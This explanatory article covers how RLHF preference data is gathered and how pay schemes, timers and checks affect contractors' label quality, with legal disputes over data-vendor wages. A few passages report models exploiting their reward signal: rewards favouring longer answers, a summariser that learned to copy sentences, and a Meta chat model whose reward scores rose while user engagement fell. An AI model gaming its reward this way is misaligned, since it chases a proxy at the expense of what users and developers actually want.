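# Why good human feedback for RLHF is hard to collect: paid contractors, volunteers and thumbs ratings

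## What human feedback does RLHF need, and who supplies it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its output. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and around 2019 they began using it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is first trained on text from the web, which makes it good at continuing text but not necessarily at answering questions. With RLHF, developers ask people which answers are better, then adjust the model until it produces more answers like those.

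RLHF relies on human judgement because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Judging answers well many thousands of times is still hard. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the method's flaws in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They listed the quality of human feedback as an open problem, along with flaws in the two models that learn from it.

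### The three steps

In RLHF, the language model first writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people judge those answers. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with a new output layer, to give each answer a single score that matches those judgements as closely as possible. Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense.

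About 40 contractors produced the human data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and the third step ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In that step the reward model supplies the whole training signal (a "proxy objective", in Lambert's term), so a mistake in the human judgements affects every new answer to which the reward model applies it.

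To save time, OpenAI had each contractor rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at one sitting. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent. The number of comparisons in a dataset can therefore overstate how much separate human judgement it contains.

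### What one wrong label does

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that connects scores with the outcomes of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss over all the comparisons:

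loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The formula is old but still used in production. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used it to train reward models for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

In an illustrative example, the reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, and a careful judge would choose A. The formula puts the probability of that choice at 73%. If the label is A, the loss is 0.31. If a tired contractor clicks B, the loss is 1.31, which leads to a larger correction in training. With a step size of 0.5 applied directly to the two scores, the correct label moves them to 1.13 and −0.13, and the predicted probability of A rises to 78%. The wrong label moves them to 0.63 and 0.37, and the probability drops to 57%. It then takes two correct labels on the same pair to bring the scores back to where they began.

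A wrong label shifts the scores of A and B e^gap times as much as a correct one, where the gap is the difference between the two scores. That is 2.7 times as much at a gap of 1 and 20 times at a gap of 3, so a careless click on an easy pair does more damage than one on a close call. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same billions of weights, so each correction also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble A and B.

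Having many people judge this pair helps against random errors. If one in ten clicks the wrong answer at random, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 between the two scores, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1. If three in ten do, the best gap is 0.85, so A is still ahead but by less. More data entrenches errors that lean the same way. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer without reading it, the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by filtering their pairs on differences in length and in the number of emojis.

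### What each form of feedback reveals

A developer can ask for other kinds of feedback besides a choice between two answers. The four common forms differ in how much effort they take and what information they leave out.

| Form | What the person does | What the developer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers | Which answer is better | By how much, and whether either is good |
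| Graded preference | Picks one and says how strongly | The order and the rough size of the gap | Whether either is good |
| Rating of a single answer | Gives a score, say from 1 to 7 | How good the answer seemed by itself | What a better answer would be, and how strict the rater is |
| Thumbs rating | Clicks up or down, or does nothing | Whether the answer pleased | Why, how much, and what would have been better |

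RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which can mislead because they don't record how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always values type A answers at 1. Type B answers are worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this in only 40% of cases and otherwise values them at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though the evaluator's own values for B average 4.

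Graded preferences recover part of this. Annotators for Meta's 2023 chat model marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a modified loss that requires a wider score gap for the stronger grades. On helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but in only 54.7% of the pairs in the weakest grade, where chance would give 50%. A year later, for data on images and text, Meta had moved to a seven-level scale and invited annotators to correct the answer they had chosen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the correction stayed optional because of a trade-off between volume and quality. Lambert notes that many developers collect such grades but reduce them to "A or B" before training.

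Ratings of single answers are less informative than they look, partly because one person's 5 is another's 3. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), adds that a single score may not separate answers of similar quality, and that a person who sees only one text can mark it as good because they have no better version to compare it with. OpenAI collected ratings from 1 to 7 for InstructGPT, but trained the reward model on the rankings.

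This weakness is more severe with a thumbs-down. If a user asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit and clicks thumbs-down on the reply, the reply may have been wrong, or it may have been right but unwelcome, too long, or a refusal. A comparison sets two answers to the same question side by side, so the label moves training towards one and away from the other. A thumbs-down only moves it away from one answer, and most of the possible alternatives are worse. A developer can still train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up for any answer, as Nie and colleagues did. That model can then rank two replies about the deposit, but only by drawing on different people's clicks on different questions, since nobody saw both replies.

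Comparisons have a weakness too, because the chosen answer may still be bad. In the safety data for *Llama 2*, both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, but one of them still went into the dataset as the "chosen" response. The developer could have learned that an answer was bad from an honest thumbs-down, but not from the comparison alone.

### Contractors, volunteers and users

The same form of feedback can come from different groups of people. ChatGPT, for example, has at times asked its users to choose between two answers, which produces comparisons from people who were using it for other purposes. The groups differ mainly in why they take part, and this affects both how much the data costs and what faults it has.

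Paid contractors do the tasks the developer sets, on prompts the developer picks, and the developer can screen and train them. OpenAI found its contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, tested them before hiring, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, pairs of contractors agreed on the better answer only 72.6% of the time. The disagreement wasn't necessarily due to carelessness, since OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with each other 73% of the time in an earlier project on summaries.

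This control is expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Vendors also plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a developer whose model is late cannot simply ask for the labels later. Many newcomers instead use AI feedback, in which a language model judges the responses. The large developers have kept their contractors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, says the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

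Recruited volunteers are unpaid. They presumably take part because the project interests them or because they can use a model for free, and they can leave whenever they get bored. Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or for a tie, comes close to this arrangement. The developer saves on wages but pays for the website, the computing needed to generate every answer, and whatever keeps people coming back.

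Product users want an answer, and any feedback they give is a by-product. Thumbs ratings cost the developer almost nothing to collect, as does implicit feedback such as whether the user continued the chat. But the feedback needs filtering, and the ratings miss everyone who did not click. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) confirms that chats which users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training Claude Opus 5, so one current model can draw on both contractors and users. Meta also used both sources for its AI characters, and it kept commissioning annotations even though it had millions of users. Its main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, while user signals played an auxiliary part because Nie and colleagues found them noisy even after extensive filtering.

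### Why the collecting never ends

Developers need new labels as the language model changes, because a reward model is reliable for answers like those it learned from, and the third step of RLHF changes the answers. As training goes on, the language model produces more of whatever scores highly, including texts that score highly only because no person ever judged anything like them. Developers therefore want "on-policy" data, which strictly means judgements of the current model's own answers ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training). Lambert writes that, in practice, answers from the same family of models are good enough.

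Nie and colleagues measured how quickly the labels go out of date. They trained a reward model on data up to 23 September 2024, and it agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of the pairs in that month's batch. Agreement fell to between 55.8% and 57.5% on the October, November and December batches, where guessing would give 50%. On comparisons from live chats, it started at 60.8% and fell to between 50.0% and 51.3%, about the level of chance. After retraining with the December batch included, the model agreed with the annotators on 74.2% of December's static pairs. The drop probably has several causes, since users' conversations changed along with the chat model, but the remedy was new labels whatever the cause.

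When training relies too heavily on a reward model, a chat model's scores can rise while users engage with it less, as happened with one of Meta's releases. By the reward model's scores on user conversations, the twelfth version of the chat model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of cases, but in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

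How often developers need to collect new feedback depends on the task. In an early experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), collecting labels throughout training was important for summaries but not for simpler style tasks. Casper and colleagues observe that collecting too often wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the model move toward outputs for which the reward model's scores mean little. For Llama 2, Meta collected weekly batches, which added up to more than 1.4 million comparisons across five successive versions of the model. As a purely illustrative figure, buying one of Lambert's small contracts for each of five versions would cost a developer $2.5 million, which shows why the price of a single datapoint matters so much to the buyer.

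Casper and colleagues class this tension between cost and quality as a fundamental limit of RLHF, which refining the method cannot remove. They expect it to push companies towards free data from product users, which brings bias. They class simple mistakes by evaluators as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could reduce them. The causes they name include boredom, fading attention and lack of time. They add that evaluators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners.

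## Does paying by the datapoint make contractors rush?

A piece rate pays contractors a fixed sum for each datapoint, however long it takes them. Casper and colleagues worry that this leads people to cut corners. A small model, in which all the numbers are illustrative, shows when rushing earns contractors more and how much checking it takes to change that.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a contractor earns p dollars per comparison, spends t minutes on each one, and picks the better answer with probability

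a(t) = 1 − 0.5·e^(−t/3).

A contractor who spends no time at all is guessing, and is right half the time. The first few minutes help a lot and later ones help less. At p = $3, with nobody checking the work, the results are:

| Minutes per comparison | Accuracy | Comparisons per hour | Hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 60 | $180 |
| 3 | 82% | 20 | $60 |
| 6 | 93% | 10 | $30 |

A contractor who is paid p per comparison and spends t minutes on each earns 60p/t per hour, so working faster always raises hourly income. Spending one minute on each comparison instead of six multiplies that income by six, but raises the label error rate from 7% to 36%. The buyer pays $3 per comparison either way.

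Now suppose the buyer catches each error with probability c, and a caught error costs the contractor F dollars. Expected hourly income becomes

60 × (p − cF·(1 − a(t))) / t.

The product cF is the average price of an error. A contractor who guesses instantly is wrong half the time and so loses cF/2 per comparison. If that is less than p, every guess still makes money, and faster guessing makes more of it. To find the most profitable pace, set the derivative of income to zero:

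(1 + t/3)·e^(−t/3) = 2p / (cF).

The left side equals 1 at t = 0 and falls as t grows, so the equation has a solution only if cF is greater than 2p. Below that threshold, slowing down always lowers the contractor's income. Just above it, checks help only a little. At cF = 2.2p, the best time is 1.5 minutes and accuracy is 70%. At cF = 4p, the best time is about 5 minutes and accuracy is about 91%. If p = $3 in this second case, a contractor who takes the best time nets about $22 an hour, while one who takes a minute per comparison loses $78 an hour.

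Refusing to pay for wrong labels falls far short of the 4p threshold. F then equals p, so cF would only reach p even if the buyer caught every error, and most buyers check far too few items to do that. If a buyer checks 5% of the items and spots every error among them, F must be 80p, or $240 per wrong label, to bring cF to 4p. Hardly any contractor would agree to such a fine, so in practice the penalty has to be the loss of the job.

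How much a contractor loses by being dismissed depends on how much better the job pays than their next-best work and how long it would have lasted. If the next-best work pays $5 an hour less, losing the job costs $240 only if it would have lasted another 48 hours. Someone who expects the project to end this week has little to lose. Careful contractors risk dismissal too. If a contractor is 91% accurate and the buyer checks 5% of their work, the buyer catches a mistake about once every 18 hours of work. A buyer who dismissed people after their first caught mistake would soon have no contractors left.

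### Rewarding the part that can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines incentive pay in jobs with several parts, some of which the employer cannot measure. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Incentive pay motivates people to work, but it also affects how they divide their attention among the parts of the job. In preference labelling, the buyer can count the comparisons but can't see how carefully the contractor read the answers.

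In a simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, a worker divides effort between a measured part of the job, n, and an unmeasured part, q. The worker finds both kinds of effort equally burdensome, so the burden depends only on the total, n + q. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind a certain amount of work, so they will do a fair amount for a fixed wage. The employer pays a wage β plus a bonus of α times the measured result, and the job is worthless to the employer if q is zero.

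When α is zero, the worker has no financial reason to prefer either part and is willing to divide attention between them as instructed. When α is above zero, only attention to the measured part earns money, so the worker moves all of it there, q drops to zero, and the employer gets nothing of value. The best contract of this kind is therefore a fixed wage with no incentive, even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

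This all-or-nothing result depends on strong assumptions. Contractors who skim two answers still learn something about them, so their label has some value. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider work in which effort on one part makes the other easier, and rewarding the measured part is more useful in that case. Labelling may be partly like this, since a contractor who has judged fifty answers about tenancy law will probably find the next one easier to judge.

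Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully. Quality is harder to monitor when the work is comparing answers, because even careful people often disagree about which answer is better. By the same reasoning, companies should prefer employees on fixed pay to outside contractors when performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that electronics firms did this with their sales staff. When AI developers buy labels through data vendors, they mostly use outside contractors instead, so it matters more how those contractors are paid.

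### What hourly pay changes

Contractors paid by the hour earn the same at any pace, so they have no reason to hurry, but no financial reason to concentrate either. In the model above, t is minutes of attention, while a timesheet records minutes at the screen. If a contractor keeps a comparison open for six minutes but thinks about it for only one, the buyer pays for six minutes and gets a label with a 64% chance of being right.

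With hourly pay, the buyer also pays for slow work. At $30 an hour, a comparison costs $3 if the contractor takes six minutes and $6 if they take twelve, while accuracy rises from 93% to 99%. The extra care may not be worth the money, but the contractor has no reason to stop. Buyers can respond with time limits or quotas, but these bring back much of the pressure. An hourly contractor who has to finish 20 comparisons an hour has three minutes for each, the same as someone on a piece rate who wants to earn $60 an hour.

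Which scheme gives better labels therefore depends on how careful people are when nobody pays them for it. Theory cannot settle that.

### What researchers found when pay changed

In one of the best-known studies of piece rates, *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) used data from the Safelite Glass Corporation, whose windshield installers moved from hourly wages to piece rates. The change raised output per worker by 44%, and profits rose too. Some of the gain may have come from more able workers joining, since Lazear expected piece rates to attract them. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) note in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that Safelite had a policy that discouraged low-quality work. The 44% figure is therefore good evidence that piece rates raise output, but weak evidence about quality when the employer can't tell good work from bad.

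Mason and Watts (2009) tested how the amount of pay affects work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, using tasks such as ordering images and finding words in a jumble of letters. People who earned more per task did more tasks, but did them no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring: the better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay did not motivate them further. They also found that workers put in more effort when they had to finish a whole bundle of tasks to get paid than when they were paid for each task.

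The model above gives another reason to doubt that a higher piece rate makes contractors more careful. Without checks, they earn the most by working as fast as possible, whatever the rate. With checks, slowing down is more profitable only if cF exceeds 2p, so raising p without changing the penalty makes rushing more attractive. Higher pay helps if it makes losing the job more painful, because F then rises too.

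Neither study shows whether paying by the item makes people rush and make more mistakes. Mao and colleagues tested this with a task from Planet Hunters, a website where volunteers search for planets around other stars. The worker sees a graph of a star's brightness over about 35 days and draws a box around any dip that a passing planet might have caused. The Planet Hunters team had added simulated dips to 250 of the 1,000 graphs, so the researchers knew where those dips were.

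The researchers randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to earn money per graph, per minute or per box. None of the payments depended on accuracy, and a banner on the screen kept a running total of earnings. In the main round, 356 workers went through more than 17,000 graphs:

| Pay | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were correct | Dips found | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
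| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | $5.58 |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | $4.80 |
| 1.97 cents per box | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | $4.80 |
| None (Planet Hunters volunteers) | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | – |

The volunteers' time may include answering some extra questions on the original website. Among the paid groups, people on a per-minute wage spent over 60% longer on each graph than those on a per-graph rate. They also idled more, for about 15% of the session compared with 10%, but even without the idle time they spent roughly 50% longer on each graph.

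The faster workers missed more dips. On the hardest graphs, workers paid per graph found a smaller share of the dips than any other group. This kind of error is hard to fix by collecting more labels, because a majority vote will miss a dip that most of the voters miss. Per-minute pay cost about 4.6 cents a graph, so the buyer would have paid 40% more to find four more dips in every hundred and get somewhat fewer false alarms.

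Workers paid per box made the opposite mistake, drawing nearly 40% more boxes than the other paid groups, with a smaller share of them correct. People did more of whatever they were paid for, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, although nobody went to the extreme. The website required at least five seconds on each graph, and workers paid per graph spent an average of 21.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a pilot with higher piece rates, workers took 25 seconds per graph when paid by the graph and 27 when paid by the minute, a gap of only 10%. The per-minute group slowed to 35 seconds in the main round, and the changed piece rates don't explain this because that group's wage stayed the same. Workers had compared their earnings on internet forums during the pilot, and before the main round Mao and colleagues asked people not to discuss the task. The 60%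 figure comes from one round of one task, and another group of workers might well produce a different number.

### Why people don't rush as much as they could

Mechanical Turk workers may take care even on a piece rate because the customer can reject their work. A rejection loses them the payment and lowers their approval rating, which can shut them out of other jobs. In Mao and colleagues' exit survey, many people said they had stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared rejection, and others seemed to care about giving the researchers good data. In the model's terms, they behaved as if there were a penalty for errors, although the researchers had not set one.

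Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, measured how much the fear of rejection matters. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, into which they had inserted 20 typos. They told some workers that they would be paid as long as they found at least one. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos on average than workers without this guarantee. Offering a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found raised the number found by 1.3. The fear of rejection therefore improved quality about as much as a bonus of twice the base pay.

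Ho and colleagues attribute this to what workers believe. Workers weigh the effort of extra care against how likely they think it is to secure the payment, whatever the buyer's real policy is. A contractor who wrongly thinks the buyer checks half of all comparisons will be careful, at least until experience suggests otherwise.

The same account may explain why Ho and colleagues disagree with Mason and Watts about higher pay. Giving everyone the extra dollar unconditionally also raised the number of typos found by 1.3, at a cost of $1.50 per worker, compared with an average of $0.97 for the conditional bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that their workers did not know how good the work had to be, so a larger payment gave them more reason to make sure their work was good enough. In earlier experiments the tasks were easy, or the instructions may have made the standard clearer. Gratitude for an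 unexpected gift seems an unlikely explanation, because in a second experiment, in which 800 workers had to spot differences between images, higher pay had much the same effect whether or not they knew about it in advance.

Bonuses made little difference on two other tasks. In one, 220 people transcribed handwriting, and those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. In the other, 400 people transcribed speech in heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, so there was plenty of room to improve, but none of three different bonus thresholds helped. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work only on "effort-responsive" tasks, which people can do better by trying harder. Workers who took an extra minute found 0.42 more typos and judged 0.17 more image pairs correctly, while time and quality had no significant relationship in either transcription task. The researchers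 acknowledge that these results are correlational. Extra time could appear to help because conscientious people are both slower and more accurate. A real benefit from taking longer could also be hidden if skilled people are both faster and more accurate.

Everyone in these experiments earned a fixed sum per job, so the experiments do not show how people would have worked for an hourly wage. They do suggest that a buyer can restore some of the care that a piece rate discourages, as long as workers believe the buyer can recognise good work.

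### From typos and planets to long answers

None of the four studies asked people to compare a chatbot's answers, and only Mao and colleagues compared piece rates with time pay while measuring both speed and accuracy. Contractors on a piece rate probably work faster and lose some accuracy on difficult items, but we can't reliably estimate from these studies how much accuracy they would lose when comparing chatbot answers.

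Long answers could well make the problem worse. At an illustrative 240 words a minute, reading two 400-word answers once takes more than three minutes, not counting any time spent checking facts. A contractor in a hurry can instead choose by length, layout or a confident tone. Errors are random in the model above, so it leaves out the bias that these shortcuts cause. Guessing also gets better results here than in proofreading, where someone who doesn't read the article finds no typos. A contractor who doesn't read the answers still agrees with a careful judge about half the time.

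The experimenters also had an answer key, which buyers of comparisons usually lack. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns that findings about pay and quality come from tasks with objectively correct answers and may not hold where performance is harder to judge. The experiment in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) is closer to preference labelling, because its Mechanical Turk workers rated content. They were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. Such a scheme could backfire with chatbot answers, because a contractor who expects the others to favour the longer answer would earn more by choosing it too.

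Other differences are to the buyer's advantage. Most of the experiments involved one short job for a stranger, whereas a contractor on a project that lasts for months has more to lose from being dismissed. Rushing also probably does little harm on comparisons where more time would not help. A contractor who can't follow either of two mathematical proofs is much like the people transcribing unfamiliar accents. Paying that contractor by the hour would raise the cost without improving the label, and the buyer would do better to find someone who knows the subject.

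Ho and colleagues recommend a test in which a small group is paid a fixed sum and the time each person takes is plotted against the quality of their work. A developer could adapt this test to find out which of its tasks people do better when they take longer. For comparisons, the developer would need pairs that experts had already judged carefully, and would have to look at easy and hard pairs separately. If accuracy on the hard pairs rises with time, a piece rate without checks will probably damage the labels on those pairs most.

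## How are feedback workers paid and timed in practice?

At least two of OpenAI's early RLHF projects paid contractors by the hour rather than by the datapoint, and data vendors now mostly advertise hourly rates. Hourly pay doesn't always remove the pressure to hurry, because some workers say their pay stops when a timer runs out.

### What OpenAI learned from its first labellers

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's researchers bought labels from Scale AI. They sent each text with four candidate summaries or continuations through an automated interface, and received the labeller's choice. They explained the task with written instructions and about 100 worked examples. In the main summary experiments, labelling took place during training, which paused whenever labels ran short.

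The model trained on 60,000 of these labels learned to summarise by copying whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for the posts and 84% for the articles. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate, but that didn't explain why labellers preferred them to summaries written by people. The researchers pointed out that labellers who mainly checked for copying could work quickly, and admitted that they had failed to detect and penalise this. By the time they identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have trained the reward model. They planned to collect future labels in batches, which would leave time for checks.

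The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was slower and involved more personal contact with labellers. The researchers hired them through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them an hourly wage "regardless of the number of comparisons completed". Before labellers saw the original post, they had to write down what they took each summary to mean, because a reader who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The researchers explained their own choices during a paid training period, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with labellers on video calls.

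Although Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour, they kept only those who met a minimum threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and they fired the weakest performers. They also collected just one label for most comparisons, to get through more of them.

Each item took longer in OpenAI's next documented project, WebGPT, a language model that answered questions by searching the web and citing pages. According to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI paid contractors by the hour rather than by the task, and a comparison took about ten minutes on average. The contractor read the question and the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. After doing the same for the second answer, the contractor rated the pair on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. At ten minutes each, the 21,548 comparisons come to about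 3,600 hours of work.

The researchers used only the overall verdict in training. They tried using some of the other ratings, but these did not significantly improve the reward model. They hoped the intermediate steps would make the verdict less noisy, but for most of the project these steps were compulsory in only a tenth of the tasks. The researchers also checked each candidate's work by hand during a paid trial lasting a few hours, and later asked contractors which shortcuts they had found. Ten contractors came from Upwork and 46 from the vendor Surge AI, but the five busiest produced about half the data.

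OpenAI chose contractors for InstructGPT by testing how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each test. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7. The paper's account of the hiring omits the pay rate and whether OpenAI paid by the hour, but the labelling screen showed a running total of time.

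In an anonymous survey, 17 of 19 InstructGPT contractors agreed that the pay was fair, and most WebGPT contractors surveyed thought so too. These surveys probably overstate how fair contractors found the pay. About half of the InstructGPT contractors didn't answer, and the WebGPT survey excluded anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks, including people who quit early.

All of these were research projects, and the later ones relied on a few dozen people whom the researchers could get to know. Commercial vendors work on a much larger scale. The privacy group noyb says Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers.

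### When the hourly wage has a timer

Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* describes how Scale AI grew partly by hiring independent contractors at hourly wages. In a lawsuit from May 2025, Chloe Agape, a former worker, alleges that the company didn't pay for all the hours worked. She did similar work for Scale as a contractor, then as an hourly employee, and finally on a salary. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* explains that each task had a time allotment, and Agape alleges that employees earned nothing for work beyond it. She also alleges that the tracking software missed meetings and phone calls, though Gazetteer SF notes that it is unclear how the software works. Scale replied that its teams work hard to make sure contributors are paid fairly, and that it would defend itself vigorously.

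If the allegation is right, this kind of hourly wage turns into a piece rate on slow tasks. Suppose the wage is w dollars an hour, the allotment is T minutes, and the task takes t minutes. Pay per hour actually worked is then

w × min(1, T/t).

The table gives illustrative figures for a wage of $30 an hour, a ten-minute allotment, and a piece rate of $5, assuming another task is always waiting.

| Minutes spent on the task | Plain hourly wage | Piece rate of $5 | Hourly wage with a ten-minute limit |
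|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $30 | $60 | $30 |
| 10 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 15 | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| 20 | $30 | $15 | $15 |

Workers on a timed wage, unlike those on a piece rate, gain nothing by finishing an easy comparison early, so they may as well use the full ten minutes. But they lose money on any comparison that needs longer, which pushes them to rush the hard ones, where extra time is most likely to improve the label. A short enough limit pushes them to rush every comparison.

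Contractors have made similar complaints about Surge AI, the vendor that supplied most of WebGPT's contractors. Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II sued it in May 2025, mainly claiming that Surge deliberately classed its annotators as independent contractors to avoid giving them employees' benefits. He also alleged unpaid training and near-impossible time limits that led to deductions from his pay. Surge did not respond to the Los Angeles Times' request for comment (*Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers*, 2025). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists time pressure, unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems of American data workers, although it adds that they value the flexibility.

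Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that the company had promised him $25 an hour and paid only a fraction of it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives have since agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims for unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), an article on AI training platforms, reports that the judge had preliminarily approved the settlement but not made a final ruling by 17 November 2026. Lawyers could receive about $4.2 million of the total.

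Neither this settlement nor the end of a federal investigation establishes whether the claims were true. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale, HireArt and Upwork on the day Agape filed her suit. Gazetteer SF reported that the Trump administration was relaxing enforcement on contract work at the time.

Better-paid workers have also sued over unpaid hours. The plaintiffs in White v. Mercor, a Texas case, allege that the vendor wrongly classed lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors, monitored their screens with a program called Insightful, and deducted hours before paying them. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor, responding to separate suits over a data breach and the monitoring of contractors' computers, said it complied with all relevant laws.

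Scale also defended its pay system in October 2026, when noyb filed privacy complaints about Outlier in four European countries. Scale called the claims unfounded in a statement to Reuters, reported in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task. It also said that a separate tool records time and screen activity on certain projects, but that contributors opt in and switch it on themselves. Knowing the rate in advance helps less if paid time is limited and contributors can't tell how long a task will take.

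These cases don't show how common timers are or how many labels they have spoiled. The lawsuits concern wages, so the plaintiffs don't need to prove that rushing made their work worse. Hourly pay can make workers rush, just as piece rates can, if the employer limits the paid minutes per task. Even OpenAI's carefully supervised labellers had to meet a standard for speed.

### From $7.50 to $400 an hour

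The hourly rate depends heavily on who the worker is and where they live. Infobae reports several of Outlier's advertised rates, collected by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers over six years. The highest figure in the table comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The last column gives the cost of ten minutes of work, the average time for a WebGPT comparison.

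| Work advertised in 2026 | Top hourly rate | Cost of ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog, in the Philippines (Outlier) | $7.50 | $1.25 |
| Swahili, in Tanzania (Outlier) | $12.50 | $2.08 |
| Doctors in the United States (Outlier) | $180 | $30.00 |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | $66.67 |

These are the maximum advertised rates, so they may be well above what a typical worker earns. Unpaid time lowers hourly earnings further. For example, a contractor who earns $25 an hour for 30 hours but spends another ten on unpaid training and waiting for tasks averages $18.75 an hour.

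The move to specialists has also changed what each datapoint contains. In 凤凰网's 2026 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a former journalist using the pseudonym Katya describes a project at Mercor where several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. 凤凰网 explains that developers began paying professionals to write down the standards for good work in their field because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough for much professional work.

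Hourly pay suits this work better than a piece rate because the length of a task is hard to predict. But the vendor then wants evidence of the hours. Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start.

Higher pay can attract people who know the subject, but it doesn't protect them from a short time limit. Posada argues that credentials raise the advertised rate but leave the platform in control of payment and conditions. Outlier's terms let it delay or suspend payments during an investigation and close an account without notice for any reason. Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, an older Scale platform that recruited image labellers in poorer countries.

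### Projects that stop without warning

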